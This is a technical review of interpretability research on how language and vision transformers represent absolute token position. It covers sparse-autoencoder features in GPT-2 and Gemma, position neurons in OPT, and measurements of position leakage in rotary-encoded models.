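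Vectors on a straight line would also allow a fixed shift, so the proposal doesn't explain why training produced a helix. Other participants suspected that layer normalisation was the reason. A long line needs some very long vectors, which normalisation shrinks, whereas a coiled curve can keep many points apart at a moderate distance from the origin. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, and argued that stable lengths help limit the effects of normalisation. Stable lengths would reduce the problem that the divisor $\sigma_j$ causes in the query–key score, but the finding doesn't show that the helix formed for this reason.

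Many heads in GPT-2 also direct surplus attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compared the query bias of each head in layers 4 to 11 with the keys from different positions. The key for the first position points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the other keys tend to point away from it. The term for the query bias and the key's position in the expansion of the score therefore favours the first position whatever the query token is. A dictionary feature dedicated to that position can represent this effect directly, but a feature shared with positions 1 to 10 would blur it.

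### After token 128

Bloom's SAEs stop working properly on texts longer than those they were trained on. Anders (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in stretches of 1,024. The reconstruction error and the number of active features were reasonable up to position 128, then both rose steeply, so the SAEs became less accurate and less sparse. GPT-2's predictions also got worse when Anders replaced its activations with the reconstructions. The damage was greatest in about layers 1 to 4. A commenter on the post put the limit at roughly 200 tokens for the last layer and at the training length for layer 0.

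At layer 0, Chughtai and Lau could trace the cause. The SAE has no features for positions 128 and above, so it can't reconstruct those position vectors $p_i$. The encoder still multiplies each of them by every row $u_k$. Training kept $u_k^\top p_i$ small for token features at the first 128 positions but didn't constrain it at later ones, so the later position vectors activate unrelated features.

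Features for early positions then activated falsely at much later ones. The helix may be partly responsible, because after a full turn the vectors again point in a similar direction within its plane. Token features also activated falsely. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" was active on the token "leep" late in the text. The resulting reconstruction was worse than a random vector of about the right length. Chughtai and Lau thought a little more training on longer texts might fix this, but did not try it.

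It is less clear that position explains the errors in later layers. One commenter on Anders's post suggested that the SAEs couldn't represent the vectors for later positions. Another agreed for layer 0 but doubted it for the other layers. Activations in all later layers are about ten times as large as those at the input, so the original position vector is only a small part of what those SAEs reconstruct. This partly supports the doubt, because if a position vector has a tenth of the length of the whole activation, omitting it adds an error of only about 1% of the squared length, much less than the observed error.

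However, the size of $p_i$ is a poor measure of how much of the stream depends on position, because heads and MLPs may have added a lot of position-dependent information to the original vector. A small unfamiliar component can also activate many wrong features, as it does at layer 0, making the error larger than the component itself. The damage is concentrated in the early layers, which fits this account reasonably well.

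The other possibility is that longer texts differ in content. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), tokens at later positions are generally harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present once the model has read more text. But content should accumulate gradually, whereas Anders found a sharp change at the training length. A participant proposed a more direct test, giving the SAE only the token embedding and adding the position vector back after reconstruction. This would settle the question for layer 0, where the cause is already fairly clear, but not for later layers, where the position vector can't simply be subtracted. Nobody in the discussion reported running the test.

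Pythia is a useful comparison because it uses rotary position encodings. If the content of longer texts caused the failures in GPT-2, SAEs trained on short stretches of text should fail on Pythia too. Chughtai and Lau remark that in practice Pythia dictionaries "don't seem to suffer the same problem", which favours position as the cause. Their remark is a single sentence that doesn't name the dictionaries or give any measurements, so it's fairly weak evidence about deeper layers. It isn't needed for the input to Pythia's first layer, which the derivation already covers.

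### Position neurons in the MLPs

Researchers had found units for position in models of this kind before anyone trained dictionaries on them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the individual MLP neurons of OPT, a family of models from Meta that also learns a vector for each position. The family ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each is either active or exactly zero at a given token. For each neuron, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between this on–off state and the position,

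$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[ r_i \log\frac{r_i}{r} + (1 - r_i)\log\frac{1 - r_i}{1 - r}\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position $i$, $r$ is its overall frequency, and $T = 2{,}048$ is the length of the texts. This measure is zero for a neuron that is active equally often everywhere, so it avoids the weakness in Chughtai and Lau's score.

Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if $I$ was above 0.05, which is a lenient threshold. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 66% of tokens in the first half of each text and 34% in the second half would just pass. Many of their neurons are much more sharply positional, though. Some are active exactly when the position falls within certain ranges, whether the text is from Wikipedia, mathematics problems or computer code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons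 have similar patterns shifted relative to one another, and all ten are needed to cover every position. An SAE trained on the same activations would have little left to disentangle.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also found position neurons in GPT-2. They compared versions of GPT-2 small and medium trained from five random starting points, and looked for neurons that were active on the same tokens in all of them. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model passed this test, and some of these responded to absolute position. The position neurons had a variety of patterns and were concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Because they recur in independently trained models, they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

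Gurnee and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find them, because the model could have put the same information directly into its position vectors. One possible reason for using an MLP is that the first attention layer reads the position vectors before any MLP has run. A pattern that only later layers use would affect the first layer's attention scores if it were part of $p_i$, but not if an MLP added it afterwards. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

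An SAE on the residual stream after layer 2 has to reconstruct whatever these neurons write there, as well as the original position vector. A transcoder for one of the early MLPs has to reproduce that MLP's output, so it should also need position features if these neurons contribute much to that output. The earlier caution that transcoders can ignore any position direction their MLP doesn't use therefore applies less to these layers of GPT-2.

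Voita and colleagues also trained two OPT-style models with 125 million parameters, one with position vectors and one without. Both had strongly positional neurons, but only the model with position vectors had neurons that switched on and off repeatedly along the text. In the other model, positional neurons indicated whether a token came before or after a certain point. This is consistent with the BOS-weight example, where a single threshold could separate early positions from late ones but not pick out a band of positions.

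Even with position vectors, the switching neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and appeared only by 300,000. A model can thus take a long time to develop units sharply tuned to position, even when it has had access to exact positions from the start. The model without position vectors also trained for 300,000 batches, so the difference between the two isn't due to a shorter training run, although training longer might have changed it.

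### Signs of position in later dictionaries

For dictionaries beyond the input layer, the evidence on GPT-2 is mostly informal. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), a forum post, averaged the activations of all features at each token position, for two sets of SAEs at all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. The first set was Bloom's. The second was trained for the post and kept only the $k$ largest activations. In the second set, the average rose and fell about twice over 1,024 tokens in most layers, which matches the two turns of the helix. The pattern disappeared when the author set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them among positions.

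The intervention is good evidence that the position vectors cause the rise and fall. It also disrupts GPT-2 generally. Removing the vectors increased both the model's prediction error and the SAEs' reconstruction error, and shuffling them increased both by less. The average over a whole dictionary cannot show whether a few position features produce this pattern or many token features each vary slightly with position. Only the first case would be a clean separation like the one at layer 0.

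In layers 1 to 3 the average rose and fell four times instead of twice. The author proposed, stressing that the idea was speculative, that position features in these layers lead to two separate groups of features and that this somehow doubles the frequency. A simpler possible explanation is that the dictionary contains pairs of features pointing in opposite directions in the plane of the helix. Their activations would follow the positive parts of $\cos \omega i$ and $-\cos \omega i$, and the sum, $|\cos \omega i|$, peaks twice per turn. The frequency would then double without the model computing anything new.

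Another informal report examines individual features in one SAE from a different set trained on GPT-2 small, also with 128-token contexts. Nine of its features were active on more than 10% of tokens. Three of these depended on position and were active on 63%, 37% and 34% of tokens. The SAE's developer thought that these three might also contain other information and wasn't sure that GPT-2 really uses features of this kind. A fourth was active on the second token of a sentence and more weakly on the next few, so it tracked position within the sentence rather than the whole text. SAEs on GPT-2 thus seem to represent position with both dense and narrow features.

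Studies of other kinds of dictionary report less about position. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The important features in the layer-10 MLP depended on layer-0 features for two-digit numbers, through a head in layer 9, and none of these features represents absolute position. Researchers have also trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers and used them to inspect every head. Their main findings concern induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, and a name-prediction task, rather than features for absolute position.

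These results are weak evidence against position features in such dictionaries. The sentences in the year task have a fixed form, so the relevant tokens are always at about the same positions, and a position feature would take nearly the same value on every prompt. In layer 10, the transcoder study selected the features that vary most between prompts, a method that would miss such a feature. A better test would score all the features of a transcoder for layers 0 to 2 by their dependence on position, as Chughtai and Lau did for the input SAE.

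### Evidence beyond GPT-2 small

Chughtai and Lau showed that features track position, but did not test how removing them affects the model's position information. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) ran this kind of test on image models, using transformers that divide an image into a grid of 196 patches and add an absolute position vector to each patch. The study trained SAEs on the residual stream entering block 2 of four such models. For each patch position, it then picked the feature most selective for the row and the one most selective for the column. Together these features covered the grid much like a coordinate system.

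Setting the selected features to zero removed most of the information about exact position. In one model, a probe could identify a patch's position 99.7% of the time from the original activations, 22.9% of the time without the position features, and 99.1% of the time when the same number of random features were removed instead. Measures of spatial structure in the four models also fell sharply, but not when the removed features were random ones matched for how often and how strongly they were active.

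After the removal, a probe could still explain about half of the variation in a patch's row and 71% in its column. Some position information therefore lies outside the features the study selected, perhaps spread thinly over features that mainly represent something else. The same may be true of language models. If so, a count of clear position features, such as the 50 in GPT-2 small, would understate how much of a dictionary depends on position.

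Position features also appear in SAEs trained on image models, so they are not specific to one SAE or to text. These SAEs take their input after attention has acted, where the clean separation at GPT-2's input layer may not hold. But the image models attend in all directions over a fixed-size grid, so the results are weak evidence of how precise such features would be in a language model that processes up to 1,024 tokens from left to right.

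The details found in GPT-2 small are less likely to carry over. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared pairs of SAEs with 12,288 features and found that two trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 55% of their features. The overlap was often much lower between SAEs trained on different datasets. Position features may be more stable than most because the position vectors don't depend on the text, but the post doesn't report their overlap separately. A second SAE at GPT-2's input could divide the same curve into a different number of ranges, such as 30 or 80.

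The helix varies between models. Yedidia made the same plot for nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. Eight showed a clear helix, but the largest, GPT-2 XL, did not. The Stanford helices were less regular and had more turns, even though these models share GPT-2's design. If dictionaries follow the geometry of the position vectors, the ranges of their features should also differ between these models.

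Positional neurons in OPT also vary with model size. Voita and colleagues found that neurons that switch on and off along the text were the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters and were absent from larger ones. Positional neurons in the larger models had broader patterns, and as model size rose from 13 to 66 billion parameters, fewer of them cleanly marked whether a token came before or after a given position. All these models learned a vector for every position, so even the larger ones had exact position at their input. A dictionary trained on that input should be able to recover it, but one trained deeper in a large model might contain only coarse position features, even without rotary encoding.

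## Dictionaries trained on rotary models

In a rotary model, a dictionary trained on the input to the first attention layer can't have position features. The derivation allows them in dictionaries trained on later activations, but doesn't determine how many there are or what form they take. Most of the evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model with 26 layers, into classes. The features in one class track a token's distance from the start of the input.

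### Searching Gemma 2 2B for position

The SAEs in the study come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The collection covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the two smaller models. Sun and colleagues used the residual-stream SAEs for the 2B model with about 16,000 features, which Lieberum and colleagues had trained on four billion tokens each.

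These SAEs read the residual stream at the end of each layer, so even the layer-0 SAE receives the output of an attention layer. The layer-0 SAE for GPT-2, by contrast, reads the stream before any attention. Lieberum and colleagues also left BOS tokens out of the training data, so the SAEs could not learn a feature for BOS, and any feature for early positions must respond to ordinary tokens.

Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. For each dense feature, they projected the residual stream $x$ at every token onto the feature's decoder direction $d$. They then compared the projection $d^\top x$ with the token's distance from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the input. The first two distances approximate position in the sentence and in the paragraph. For the comparison they used Spearman's $\rho$, which correlates ranks, so $|\rho|$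 is high for any steady rise or fall, straight or curved. They counted a feature as positional if $|\rho|$ was above 0.4 for at least one of the distances.

They found features of all three kinds. Those for position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those for position in the whole input appear throughout the model. In the plots, the features that pass the threshold form groups of outliers, so its exact value probably matters little.

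Layer 5 has an example of each kind. One feature is strongest at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. Another responds to the beginnings of paragraphs but not to extra newlines that Sun and colleagues inserted purely as formatting, which suggests that it responds to real paragraph breaks and not just the newline character. The third tracks position in the whole input.

Sun and colleagues think it is reasonable for a model to represent position densely, because position is always relevant to the next prediction. For example, predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the model is. They suggest that the model may keep this information along a consistent direction in the residual stream, which the SAE then learns.

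### Two features for one line

Many dense features come in antipodal pairs, which are two features with nearly opposite directions. The reason is that activations can't be negative. Suppose the stream contains a quantity $t$ along a direction $d$, and $t$ is positive at some tokens and negative at others. One feature can represent only the positive half of this line, so the SAE needs a second feature for the other half:

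$$t\,d = \max(t, 0)\,d + \max(-t, 0)\,(-d).$$

If $t$ is positive about half the time, each feature is active on about half of all tokens.

Sun and colleagues measured how closely a feature $i$ matches this description with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(u_i, u_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 when some other feature has nearly opposite vectors in both places. (A near-duplicate would also score close to 1, but they didn't see any.) Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The two features of a pair have nearly the same correlation with position, apart from the sign, so a count of dense position features may be up to twice the number of directions that carry position.

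The causal mask should produce a line of this kind for distance from the start, as in the BOS-weight example. An SAE could describe it with one feature for early tokens and an opposite one for late tokens. The features Sun and colleagues found have this form, but they did not trace them to particular heads, so their results don't show that the causal mask produces them.

Such a line might also explain why, as Chughtai and Lau remarked, SAEs for Pythia don't seem to fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. In the BOS-weight example, the weight falls from 0.07 at position 128 to 0.01 at position 1,000, which is only about 6% of the line's length. Unlike an SAE for GPT-2, one trained on 128-token texts from such a model would thus encounter almost nothing new at later positions.

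### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an accident of how SAEs train, which would make their correlation with position less interesting. They trained SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features at layer 25, the last layer of the model, then removed the subspace spanned by the dense features' directions from the activations. New SAEs trained on the remaining activations had very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared again.

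If the training procedure created dense features regardless of the data, it should have created them in both cases. The test is therefore good evidence that dense features in general reflect something in the activations. Longer training also didn't reduce their number.

The removal test at layer 25 is much weaker evidence about position features, because the dense features there are rather different from those in early layers. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, about 40% of the dense features align with directions that have little direct effect on the next-token prediction, and about 20% promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of all the layers. The subspaces were similar across layers 0 to 4 and across layers 10 to 22, but those of the last few layers differed clearly from the early ones. Most of what they removed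 at layer 25 probably has little to do with the layer 5 features that track position in a sentence or paragraph. Testing position features would require removing only their directions, at an early layer, and checking whether a new SAE learns replacements.

### How much the correlations establish

A rank correlation of 0.4 is fairly modest, since distance then accounts for about 16% of the variance in the ranks of the projections. With about five million tokens, chance is not a concern, but a feature near the threshold could mainly represent something other than distance.

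The threshold does exclude features that respond only to the first few tokens. Suppose a direction separates the first $n$ tokens from all later ones and is otherwise unrelated to position. With $p = n/1024$, its rank correlation with position is

$$|\rho| = 3p(1-p).$$

This gives a correlation of only 0.07 for $n = 25$, the range in which Ruscio and colleagues detected most of the absolute position in attention scores. The correlation reaches 0.4 when $n$ is about 160, so the features that Sun and colleagues found must vary with position over a substantial part of the text.

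Part of this variation may come from the text. If the sampled texts began at the start of documents, the early tokens would include many titles, names and introductions, and a feature for that content would correlate with position. Starting the same documents at random points would separate the two explanations, because only a position feature would still correlate with distance from the new start.

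Using projections also limits what the results show about the dictionary. Sun and colleagues chose projections because they expected the direction itself to encode position, whether or not the feature passes its activation threshold. This is a sensible way to test whether the residual stream contains position, but a projection also picks up contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps with $d$, and it varies at tokens where the feature is inactive. If a feature is active on only 15% of tokens, its activation can't distinguish positions among the other 85%, even if the projection does.

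The most important gap is that they did not ablate any position feature. For some other classes of dense features, they removed the direction and measured the change in the model's uncertainty about the next token. For others, they added the direction and judged the text the model then wrote. No comparable experiment shows whether Gemma uses its position directions. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained SAEs on small models that add up marked numbers. Three to five features out of several hundred correlated strongly with quantities such as the number or positions of the marked tokens, but setting them to zero barely changed accuracy. The same could be true of position features in Gemma, although a language model has more reasons to use position than those small models.

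The study also covers only one rotary model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level at each layer, and it explains less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues add that dense features may be mixtures. Because many of them are active together, an SAE can reconstruct the same activations from different combinations of directions, and the combination it learns may not be the one the model uses.

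### Distance from the start and distance from a boundary

A position encoding can supply a token's distance from the start of the text, but none supplies its distance from the last full stop. A token at position 300 may be two tokens into a sentence in one text and twenty in another, so the model also needs the position of the last full stop to compute this distance.

The model can compute a token's position in its sentence through attention. A head could give full stops high scores that fall with the offset, so that the weight on the last full stop shrinks as the sentence goes on. Learned and rotary encodings can both supply the offset, but the head also has to detect full stops.

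The sentence and paragraph features in Gemma are therefore weak evidence about whether rotary encoding keeps position out of the stream. Similar features should occur under any encoding, and one of the dense features in the informal report on GPT-2 small did track position within the sentence. The Gemma features may not strictly measure distance, since a feature that is active on words that typically open a sentence would also correlate with distance from the last full stop. Full stops and newlines also tend to occur together, so features that track distance from one usually track distance from the other, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single feature may combine both.

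Only the context-position features are directly relevant to the encoding, because GPT-2 receives each token's distance from the start at its input and a rotary model doesn't. These features appear throughout Gemma, which is the best evidence from a language-model dictionary that position information returns to the residual stream after attention, although the features may be responding to introductory content instead.

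### Ranges in GPT-2 and gradual change in Gemma

The position features at GPT-2's input each cover a local range of positions, while the dense features in Gemma follow directions along which position changes gradually. The encoding may explain this difference, but so may the searches, which differed in where in the model the dictionary was applied and in what they could detect. The image models in the table come from *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, which applied the same search to models with added position vectors and models with rotary encoding.

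| Model | Where the dictionary reads | What the search looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, learned position | before the first attention layer | any feature with a high average activation at some position | about 50 features, mostly for local ranges |
| Gemma 2 2B, rotary | after each layer | dense features whose projection rises or falls steadily | gradual change along dense directions |
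| Image models, added position vectors | after two blocks | features concentrated in a row or column | 18 to 24 features per model, mostly for narrow bands |
| Image models, rotary | after two to ten blocks | features concentrated in a row or column | no comparable features |

The search in Gemma could not have found features like those in GPT-2. A feature that fires only at positions 40 to 50 is active on about 1% of the tokens in a 1,024-token text, far below the 10% threshold for a dense feature. Rank correlation also misses position features that don't rise or fall steadily. GPT-2's position vectors make about two turns over 1,024 tokens, so their projection onto a direction in the plane of the helix is a wave with two full periods. The wave's rank correlation with position is at most 0.375, even without noise from content. These directions would have failed the test if Sun and colleagues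 had run it on GPT-2's input.

A search for dense features also tends to find lines in any model. Sun and colleagues found antipodal pairs in an SAE at layer 11 of GPT-2 small and in Gemma, and with two different SAE activation functions. The informal report on GPT-2 also included dense features that depend on position. Gradual change is therefore not unique to rotary models, and it doesn't seem to depend much on the type of SAE.

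Depth alone probably doesn't turn ranges into gradual change either. The image models with added position vectors have narrow bands after two attention layers. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found a wave in the average feature activation at most layers of GPT-2 small, which suggests that later layers still receive a curved arrangement of positions.

The encoding probably affects which features an SAE learns through the shape of that arrangement. If positions lie along a straight line, one antipodal pair of features can reconstruct all of them with a single active feature per token, and extra features would not improve reconstruction because they would point in the same two directions. If positions lie along a curve, the direction changes along it, so an SAE needs a series of features that each cover a local range. Narrow features for late positions are unlikely in Gemma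 because the signal from the mask changes so little late in a text.

Narrow features for the first few positions are more plausible, because the signal changes fastest there and different heads could combine to make a curve. Such features would be active on less than 1% of tokens, so nobody would have noticed them in a study of dense features. A fairer search would calculate, for every feature in the dictionary, the share of activation variance that position explains. This measure treats ranges, waves and steady slopes alike, and also shows whether a feature mixes position with content.

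### The same search under both encodings

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* comes closest to a controlled comparison of the features. It scores each feature by dividing its average activation in its most active row by its average over the whole image, and does the same for columns. A score of 1 means the feature is equally active everywhere, and a score above about 6 means it is concentrated. In the four models with added position vectors, the selected features had average scores between 5.2 and 9.8. In one rotary model, the most selective features at five depths scored at most 3.4, and in another the highest score at the one depth examined was 1.8.

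These low scores rule out narrow bands but not gradual change. In this study's 14-row images, a feature whose activation rises evenly from zero in the top row to its maximum in the bottom row scores 2. One that is inactive in the upper seven rows and rises evenly through the lower seven scores 3.5. The rotary image models could therefore contain slopes like those in Gemma that this search would have missed. The scores don't show that such slopes exist, since a feature for sky or grass would also be more active at one end of an image.

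The SAEs were also worse on the rotary models. The study measures how closely the similarity between two image patches follows their distance on the grid. In one rotary model, passing the activations through the SAE raised this measure by up to 0.21 with no features removed, compared with about 0.06 in two models with added position vectors. In the other rotary model, zeroing 22 features lowered it only from 0.95 to 0.86, well short of the 30% drop set in advance as the minimum for a useful intervention. The failure to find position features may therefore be partly due to the dictionaries.

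The rotary image models did contain information about absolute position. A third of the way through the network, probes identified the row or column of patches at the edge of the image with 95–100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 14–56% at the centre. Patches at an edge have neighbours on only one side, which gives the model a fixed reference point for working out position. The start of the text provides a similar reference point under a causal mask. The SAEs evidently did not turn this positional information into clear features.

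Differences in training also complicate the comparison. One rotary model shares its training recipe with a model that has added position vectors, and both classify about 84.6% of test images correctly. But the study includes no SAE for that second model, so every comparison of features is between models that were also trained differently. Training two language models that differ only in position encoding, and fitting the same SAE at the same layers, would remove this problem.

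### Transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Many transcoders exist for rotary models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public ones for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, along with cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also cites cross-layer transcoders for two small Qwen3 models. As of October 2026, however, no published study seems to have systematically searched any of these dictionaries for features of absolute position. The lack of such a study is not evidence that these features are absent. Researchers have found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for counting characters within a line, but this count is a different quantity from absolute position.

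*Circuit Insights* (2025) tried to describe transcoder features from the model's weights alone. The descriptions passed a check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama, and the paper names rotary encoding as a likely reason why the method works less well in the last two. That explanation is doubtful, because rotary encoding changes queries and keys but not a token's own path through the residual stream to the MLP, and the three models also differ in size and training. The result concerns features that respond to particular tokens and doesn't show whether any respond to position.

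Gemma Scope's transcoders for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B offer an easy way to start filling the gap. Researchers could run the SAE study's texts through them and score every feature for its dependence on position. If a position feature improved a transcoder's predictions, that would be evidence that the MLP's output depends on position. The SAE study can't provide this evidence.

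## Measurements and ablations of absolute position in rotary models

The dense features in Gemma suggest that absolute position returns to the residual stream of a rotary model, but dictionaries can only show this indirectly. Researchers have also measured it without dictionaries, either in attention patterns or by averaging activations over many texts. The most detailed measurements so far are by Ruscio and colleagues, who supplied the softmax derivation, but some of their numbers contradict each other.

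### A measure of leakage

Ruscio and colleagues ran models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families on 64 chunks of Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. For each head they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query position $i$ and a key position $j$, and fitted two regressions to the head's attention values $\ell_{ij}$:

$$\text{base: } \ell_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{full: } \ell_{ij} = f(i-j) + \beta i + \gamma j + \varepsilon.$$

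The function $f$ has one free parameter for every offset, so it can take any shape. This matters because a rotary score is a sum of cosines of the offset. A straight line would fit it badly, and the regression might then credit absolute position with the misfit. Leakage is the gain in explained variance from adding the two positions:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}.$$

Since $f$ already absorbs anything that depends on $i - j$, the two extra terms amount to a single slope along the text. The measure therefore detects a steady drift but can miss a dependence on absolute position that rises and falls.

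Leakage averaged over heads was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, so absolute position explained one to two percent of the variance beyond what the offset explained. Single heads reached 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In Llama-3.2-1B, leakage was about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia, so introductory content can't account for that leakage, though it might account for Gemma's position features.

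Most of the leakage came from the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, leakage was 0.296 for queries at the first five positions, 0.080 for the next seven, 0.032 for the next thirteen, and 0.003 for the last 56.

### Scores or weights

Ruscio and colleagues define leakage in terms of query–key scores before softmax, but they attribute much of it to the softmax denominator, which can't affect those scores within the same layer. Their layer-by-layer results show which quantity they measured.

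The reported leakage must be measured on attention weights after softmax, or on something computed from them, such as their logarithms. The first attention layer reads the same token embeddings with or without a causal mask, so its query–key scores are also the same. If leakage were measured on those scores, removing the mask would not change it in the first layer. In fact, removing the mask leaves 15% to 30% of the leakage in every layer of Qwen, 50% to 70% in every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and about half in Mistral's first layer.

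Part of the leakage then comes from the softmax denominator, whatever the residual stream contains. This effect can write position into the stream, as in the BOS-weight example, but $\Delta R^2$ doesn't measure whether it does. The leakage relevant to a dictionary is the part that comes from the stream itself.

### What remains without the mask

Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask at every layer, without retraining, so that each token could attend to the whole text. Leakage fell to 35% of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. They attribute the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the leakage that disappeared to the mask.

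This split is rough. The mask is a main route by which position reaches the stream, so removing it probably also removes some of the stream's position information. That would make the remainder too small. On the other hand, the softmax denominator still depends on position without the mask. It becomes

$$Z_i = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} \exp f(i-j),$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. Every query now has the same number of terms, but the first token has neighbours only after it and the last only before it, so the terms cover different offsets. Ruscio and colleagues treat this sum as constant, which holds only for a head that ignores offset. Some of the remainder could be an effect of the text's two ends.

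The overall remainders also conflict with the paper's results for individual layers. Each overall remainder is an average of the layers' remainders, weighted by each layer's original leakage, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them, but in all three models it is below the smallest.

| Model | Overall | Range over layers | Average over layers | From position ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
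| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.50–0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.09 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | about 0.5–0.9 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

As a check, the last column uses the leakage values that Ruscio and colleagues also report for seven ranges of query position. It divides the sum of these values without the mask by the sum with it. The result agrees closely with the average over layers, so the error is more likely to be in the overall figures, although the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

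The evidence supports the main finding that, in all three models, attention weights depend on absolute position in a way that offset doesn't explain, mostly within the first 25 tokens. Removing the mask reduces this dependence, proportionally most in Qwen. The size of the residual stream's share is uncertain, since in Mistral it could be 12% or 66%. The paper also reports that this share grows from 18% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model to about 36% in models with three and eight billion, but this is uncertain too because it relies on the doubtful overall calculation.

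Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences between models to architecture. They say that Qwen's remainder is small because its rotation frequencies are stretched, and that Mistral's grows with depth because of sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. But the models also differ in training data, and only Qwen lacks a BOS token. A window of several thousand tokens also wouldn't exclude anything in a 256-token text, so it could matter only through its effect on training.

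Another ablation switched off the rotation and kept the mask, which raised leakage by a factor of two to three. Ruscio and colleagues think the rotation normally hides the stream's position information, and that switching it off makes this information readable. Heads without offset information may also spread their attention more widely. The softmax denominator would then keep growing for longer, and leakage would increase without any new information from the stream.

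They also replaced the BOS embedding with that of a random token, again with the mask off. In Llama-3.2-3B this cut the remaining leakage at the first five positions by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. They attribute the cut to the activation at the first position, which is the same in every text that starts with BOS. However, this is true only when the mask stops the first token from attending to others, and they ran this test without the mask. The test shows that the unmasked model uses BOS as a landmark, but it is weaker evidence about the model in normal use.

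### Searching for one positional direction

If the residual stream had a single direction for position, an SAE could represent it with one antipodal pair of features, and researchers could remove it to test what the model uses it for. Ruscio and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.2-1B by projecting out the direction in one layer's activations that best predicts a token's position. This reduced mean leakage by only 3%, compared with 8% from zeroing the 52 heads that attend most strongly to the first token and 17% from zeroing 52 random heads.

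The right control for the 3% would have been removing a random direction. The 17% is not a fair comparison because it comes from zeroing fifty-two heads, about a tenth of the model, which disturbs far more than removing one direction does. The head results do suggest that general damage lowers leakage, and that heads attending to the first token are not a special source of it.

Removing the direction also couldn't eliminate all of the leakage, because it leaves the causal mask in place and so can't affect the arithmetic of the softmax denominator. If the residual stream accounts for 18% of leakage in this model, the removal eliminated about a sixth of the leakage it could have affected. A larger residual share would make the result more disappointing, because the removal would have eliminated a smaller fraction of that leakage.

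The regression direction and the leakage measure also depend on different positions. A regression that predicts position over 256 tokens mostly fits later tokens, because the first five positions make up only 2% of the data, but leakage comes mostly from those five. A direction that tracks gradual change through the text may therefore exist but have little effect on leakage. Later layers can also write position back after the direction is removed.

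The result is therefore evidence against a single direction that controls all position-dependent attention. It is compatible with the dense position features in Gemma, which correlate with position but may contribute little to attention. Testing those features would require removing a larger subspace, fitted separately to early and late tokens, and measuring the effect on attention scores.

### Absolute position in the scores themselves

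Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, do measure scores before softmax. They start with a model without position encoding, trained weights or MLPs, whose inputs are random unit vectors. In the first layer, each token adds to its own vector a weighted average of the vectors it can see. If the inputs are unrelated, the normalised score in the second layer between positions $i > j$, counting from one, is

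$$\frac{2}{(e + i - 1)\,h(i)\,h(j)}, \qquad h(j) = \frac{\sqrt{(2e + j - 1)^2 + (j - 1)}}{e + j - 1}.$$

$h(j)$ is the length of the vector at position $j$ before normalisation. It is 2 at the first position, about 1.26 at the tenth, and approaches 1 at later positions. A given query therefore scores later keys higher than early ones, although the inputs contained no position information and the weights were untrained.

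With rotary encoding added to a simulation of this model, the second layer's scores depended strongly on offset. Subtracting the average score for each offset left a pattern that depended on absolute position. This pattern disappeared without the causal mask.

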